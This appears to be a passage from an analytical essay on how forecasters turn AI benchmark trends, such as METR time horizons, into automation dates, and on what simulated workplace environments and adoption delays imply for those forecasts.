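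The time of people who can judge the results remains scarce. For each new model tested on RLI, people must inspect up to 240 deliverables, many of them in specialized programs. That is practical for a benchmark, but not at the scale of training. DeepSeek's first R1 run required more than five million graded attempts. At ten minutes each, people would have needed over 800,000 hours to grade them. Until automatic judges improve, labs can measure progress on this kind of work much more easily than they can train for it.

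## What the evidence implies for forecasts of task automation

Forecasters turn a benchmark trend into an automation date by extending the trend, deciding what score would count as automation, and adjusting for the difference between benchmark tasks and real work. Ryan Greenblatt did this in late 2025 to judge Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic meant systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields, and Greenblatt took this to include fully automated AI research. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he extended METR's trend to the end of 2026 and got a 50% time horizon of 16 hours. He guessed that the horizon for engineering tasks inside an AI company would be half as long, or eight hours. A model that completes eight-hour tasks half the time is far from automating a research lab, so he gave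 Anthropic's forecast about a 6% chance of coming true.

Choosing the benchmark score that corresponds to automation is harder than extrapolating the trend in scores. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's time horizons to predict when a leading AI company would rather fire its programmers than give up AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite horizon does.

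In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, gives one reason for the doubt. Several programmers can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but they can split a month-long project. If AI agents could reliably finish 80-hour tasks, a team of them might be able to complete a software project of any size. However, dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might be a two-month task. The horizon needed for that project could therefore be anywhere from 80 hours to six months (about 1,000 hours), a range of more than three and a half doublings.

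Most of the bias in these forecasts enters when forecasters adjust benchmark trends for real work. Benchmark makers need tasks they can score, and developers need the same kind of task for reinforcement learning, so the skills with the longest records of progress are also the ones models have been trained on most. A forecaster who applies the same growth rate to settling a dispute between the heads of sales and marketing assumes that this skill will improve as fast without that training. Forecasts can also underestimate progress, because some work is even easier to check than the benchmark tasks.

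### The same trend for different kinds of work

Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks in February 2026. A 50% chance of finishing four weeks' work, or 160 hours, would require a horizon 13.3 times as long, which is 3.7 doublings. That would take 13 months if the horizon doubles every three and a half months and 26 months if it doubles every seven.

The answer depends on the kind of work. The table below uses Greenblatt's estimates that the horizon is 20 times METR's for easily checked software and a third to a half of METR's for tasks inside AI companies. The last row shows a hypothetical office skill with a horizon one hundredth of METR's, about the gap METR once found for operating a computer through its screen.

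| Kind of work | Horizon in February 2026 | 160 hours, doubling every 3.5 months | 160 hours, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that is cheap to check | 240 hours | already reached | already reached |
| METR's tasks | 12 hours | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| Tasks inside AI companies | 4 to 6 hours | July to September 2027 | late 2028 to early 2029 |
| Imaginary office skill | 7 minutes | early 2029 | early 2032 |

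In this table, even a hundredfold gap between two kinds of work delays the date by a fixed number of doublings. That holds only while both horizons grow at the same rate. In April 2026, Greenblatt thought the gap between METR's tasks and company tasks wasn't growing rapidly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. If the office skill's horizon doubled every ten and a half months, a third of the rate in the faster column, it would reach 160 hours in 2035.

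The starting point is also uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings. Measurement error alone could therefore move every forecast date by about one year at the faster pace and two years at the slower one.

Many employers would also want a model to succeed more than half the time. Greenblatt's extrapolation for the end of 2026 gave a time horizon of 16 hours at 50% reliability but only three hours at 80%. Requiring 80% reliability would therefore delay a given time horizon by about 2.4 doublings, or 8 to 17 months.

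### How earlier forecasts turned out

At the start of 2025, some people expected larger RL runs to bring a jump in capabilities. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives an eight-hour horizon by August as an example of such a jump. GPT-5, which came out that month, reached only a little over two hours, so there was no such jump. Progress had still sped up, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record.

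Forecasters made the opposite mistake in 2026 and underestimated progress. On January 14, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. A few weeks later, Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. In February, Cotra decided that her forecast was much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours. The faster column of the table implies about 95 hours by the end of December.

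Greenblatt's trend-based forecast of 16 hours also looks too low, since by May the best models were too capable for METR's tasks to measure. But neither forecast will get an exact score, because the benchmark reached this limit before the forecast date. Resolved forecasts are needed to tell which methods to trust, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count the shortage of them among the field's main weaknesses in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND.

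Anthropic's forecast should be easier to score. Greenblatt proposed a deadline of July 2027. The forecast fails if, by then, AI obviously can't fully automate AI research, do the remote part of scientific research at most companies, or do the vast majority of remote office jobs.

### What forecasters assume about environments

Mechanize's founders assumed in 2025 that simulated workplaces would make full automation possible, but that it would take decades. Barnett and colleagues wanted to simulate everything people do at work, including long tasks with no clear criteria for success, which are the hardest to build graders for. Ege Erdil estimated 20 to 30 years, or between 2045 and 2055. When Patel interviewed the founders, Tamay Besiroglu suggested taking about five years, or 20%, off that estimate.

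Much of the company has since moved to Google. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (Dina, 2026) reported talks in August about a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, or over $40 million per employee. Google had finished hiring Mechanize's talent by September, according to *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (Sina, 2026). A price that high suggests that people who can build good coding environments are scarce. It is weaker evidence of what sets the pace at the frontier, because Google was trying to catch up in coding.

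Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has moved his forecast earlier. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gave 2040 as his median for full automation in a November debate with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil put the chance that AI surpasses every human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They differ mainly over whether better AI can keep speeding up AI research with a fixed supply of computers and of data not generated by models. Erdil doubts that it can, consistent with his earlier view that progress needs new material from outside. Kokotajlo expects automated research to remove current limitations fairly quickly, including models' need for so much data. If Kokotajlo is right, the number of workplaces that companies have simulated by then will matter very little.

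Greenblatt, who had expected environments to keep progress on trend, raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30% in April 2026, according to Redwood Research. He did so partly because of the strong results on huge software projects. He expected the 50% horizon on software that is easy to check to reach years or decades by the end of 2026, though the 90% horizon might still be only hours or days.

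Even so, he thought skill at such projects would speed up AI research only moderately. It helps with building internal tools, or with writing fast code for an experiment that is already specified. But most AI research has results that take a lot of resources to check, or requires good judgment to choose and interpret the experiments. He thought that, at the pace of progress at the time, models were at least several years from matching the best researchers' judgment.

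A month later, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of nearly the same event by the same date at more than 60%. He says he based this on public information (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 455*). Sarma and colleagues had noted that forecasters with similar training often disagree this much about the same data, so the gap between 30% and 60% is not unusual.

Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind the most. In December 2025 he dismissed the idea that labs could first automate an AI researcher and then let it work out how models can learn on the job. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects roughly that. He thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and that by 2030 it will be at least as good as the top experts in every field.

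Patel still thinks that today's models are worse than people at almost everything, and says they can't edit his videos (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). But his argument about skill-by-skill training now has a narrower conclusion. Such training may still be a poor way to automate office work, but labs may need to do it for only one job, AI research.

| Forecaster | Earlier forecast | Latest forecast | Role of environments |
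|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | 2025: 20 to 30 years until AI can do any computer job | November 2026: full automation, median 2040 | Models need practice on realistic work |
| Greenblatt | About 15% for fully automated AI research by end of 2028 | April 2026: just under 30% | Better ones keep progress on trend |
| Patel | December 2025: a decade or two for 95% of knowledge work | November 2026: superintelligence by 2030 | A sign of poor learning, which automated research could fix |
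| Kokotajlo | August 2026: even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 | November 2026: likely in 2027 | Matter little once AI research is automated |

All four forecasters moved their dates earlier, but they are forecasting different events, so the gaps between their dates don't show how much they disagree. Greenblatt, for example, put his median for "parity" in AI research at early 2031, meaning that a leading company would do better to fire all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. His median was late 2034 for parity in everything needed to maintain and improve AI and to win wars, including factory work.

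### The November revisions

Most of the November changes stem from METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call this finding the biggest single influence on their new forecast. They infer that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, the probability of such a speedup by November was less than 4% under the most aggressive version of their model.

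They now use several methods in place of the time horizon. One extrapolates the growth in the speedup that Anthropic's staff report from using AI, and forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in mid-2028. Another extrapolates the share of Anthropic's work that AI does by itself, and forecasts late 2027. When they adjust their full model to fit METR's estimate, the median is February 2027. These forecasts differ by well over a year even though they all start from data about one company. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is less likely than not, and that some forecasters are overreacting.

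Cotra's calculation shows why METR's estimate made such an impression. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that capabilities depend on both training compute and better methods, so doubling the overall pace would require methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, methods improve with the square root of the researchers' work, so that work has to speed up 4 to 9 times. Cotra's best guess for the present is about 10 times, because faster progress uses up the easiest improvements sooner, and Anthropic's staff report about 12. If AI's help keeps growing with its abilities, she says, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

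The new methods still have the old bias. METR measured Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks, using an index built from benchmarks. Models could be improving twice as fast at these tasks while improving much less at the judgment that research also requires. A forecast that assumes the doubling applies to both would then predict automation too early. Agreement among the November forecasts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely on the same heavily redacted report.

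### Is AI research as easy to check as mathematics?

Patel's new forecast depends on this question. In mathematics, where a proof can be checked step by step, AI went from struggling with high-school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. Patel grants that models are best at the easily verified parts of mathematics. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that models can ask powerful questions or discover new fields. But Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, because labs want a recipe that trains a better model and don't need a theory of why it works. They can check a new recipe by its pretraining loss, for example.

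Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that somebody first has to turn a vague goal into a score that models can't game. She thinks this requires data and environments and is most of the work of building general AI. Patel replied that good general measures exist, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. He also argued that AI researchers can improve data without being experts in other fields. He cited a study he helped fund, which found that pretraining text had improved mainly through better filtering and machine-written material.

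That answer is good for pretraining text but weaker for simulated workplaces. Environment companies hire finance workers, doctors and lawyers because AI researchers don't know what a good result looks like in those jobs. Patel's argument therefore works best if automated researchers find a method that makes practice in simulated workplaces unnecessary.

The comparison with mathematics also leaves out the cost of testing ideas. A computer can check a finished proof cheaply, but finding out whether an idea improves a large model can require an expensive training run. Greenblatt considers this expense a major limit on what AI can do for research by trial and error. Small experiments cost less, but some improvements appear only at large scale.

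Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan tested open-ended research directly by having AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. This is evidence that agents can't yet run a research project alone, though a lab cares more about better models than about publishable papers. METR's finding is more favorable to Patel, because it suggests AI can speed up research considerably while people still choose the problems.

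### The cost of training job by job

If no such shortcut arrives, the cost of automating office work depends on how much a model's practice on one employer's work helps it with another's. The *WorkFactory* collection has 112,686 tasks for 612 occupations, or about 184 for each. Having experts write that many tasks at $1,000 each would cost about $113 million, roughly what the data company Mercor took in every five weeks in the first half of 2026. A collection of that size would be enough if 184 accounting tasks could prepare a model to do the accounts at any company.

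Now suppose that nothing carries over, because every company has its own software, rules and customers. The United States has roughly 6 million employers. If each needed just 184 tasks of its own, that would be 1.1 billion tasks, at a cost of $1.1 trillion. The truth could be anywhere in between:

total cost = $113 million + (local share × $1.1 trillion)

where the local share is the fraction of the 184 tasks that each employer would need to have written for itself.

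| Local share | Tasks per employer | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | $113 million |
| 1% | about 2 | $11 billion |
| 10% | about 18 | $110 billion |
| 100% | 184 | $1.1 trillion |

Even two local tasks per employer would cost about 100 times as much as the whole shared collection. Transfer therefore has a far larger effect on the total cost than the price per task, which mostly ranges from $200 to $2,000.

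The highest figure, $1.1 trillion, wouldn't rule out automation. It is about 6% of total annual US pay, which Barnett and colleagues put at about $18 trillion, so it would be a bargain for the economy as a whole if it automated most work. But it comes to $184,000 per employer, which a bank could easily afford but a shop with three employees couldn't justify. Large companies would probably adopt job-by-job training first, and many small ones might never adopt it.

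The real cost could be higher. The calculation leaves out copies of software, which cost $20,000 to $300,000 each. It also leaves out training compute, which at Mechanize's rate of $2,400 a task would add $2.6 trillion in the worst case. A large employer has many occupations and would need a set of tasks for each. Some tasks would go out of date whenever the company changed its rules. 184 tasks may also be far too few, since DeepSeek used more than 24,000 for coding alone.

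Other omissions could make it much lower. He and colleagues generated tasks for 18 cents each in their experiments, and at that price all 1.1 billion would cost about $200 million. But those were not local office tasks, and a model can't generate a realistic task about a company rule without information about that rule. If the rule is written down, the employer may not need training tasks, because the model can read the rule while it works.

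The transfer experiments don't establish which row of the table is closest. Microsoft's browser agents improved much less on real websites than in familiar applications, so practice carried over only partly. But moving to a different employer that uses the same software is a different kind of transfer from moving to a new website. It could be much stronger, since the menus stay the same, or it could fail because the knowledge that matters is specific to each employer.

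### From capability to use

A company can also leave a capable model unused. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects on society more than its capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an early version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

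Kapoor and his co-authors give medicine as an example. AI may well speed up the discovery of new drugs, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They don't treat this delay as fixed, and ask whether testing itself could become faster. But a better simulated laboratory wouldn't shorten the trials, so on this view the supply of environments affects when a model can do the research more than when patients benefit.

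New companies may be able to avoid some of these delays. A hospital has to change its procedures and retrain its staff before it can use AI widely, while a business that starts out with AI has no old procedures to change. Epoch AI gives the example of Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates. Competition from such businesses could push older ones to change faster, but it would have less effect in fields where the law requires a human professional or customers insist on one.

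People's use of AI at work is still fairly limited. In Epoch AI polling reported in August 2026, people who used AI for work mostly used it for only part of a task. That alone doesn't show whether capability or adoption is the limit. An employee may hand over only part of a report because the model would get the rest wrong, or because the company doesn't let it access the customer database. Epoch AI suspects that capability still matters, and guesses that adoption would rise if models could operate ordinary software quickly and reliably.

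A large survey of AI researchers suggests they also expect a long delay, although it dates from 2023. Sarma and colleagues report a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labor, which they say requires economic deployment as well as capability. Some of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording, since framing the same question differently moved the answers by 10 to 15 years. The estimate for full automation of labor was 2164 in the previous year's survey, so the researchers' answers are not very stable either.

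Programming shows how far tasks can be automated without eliminating a job. Erdil and colleagues point out that compilers, which translate programs into instructions a computer can run, now generate nearly all machine code. Programmers once wrote this code by hand, then moved on to deciding what the programs should do.
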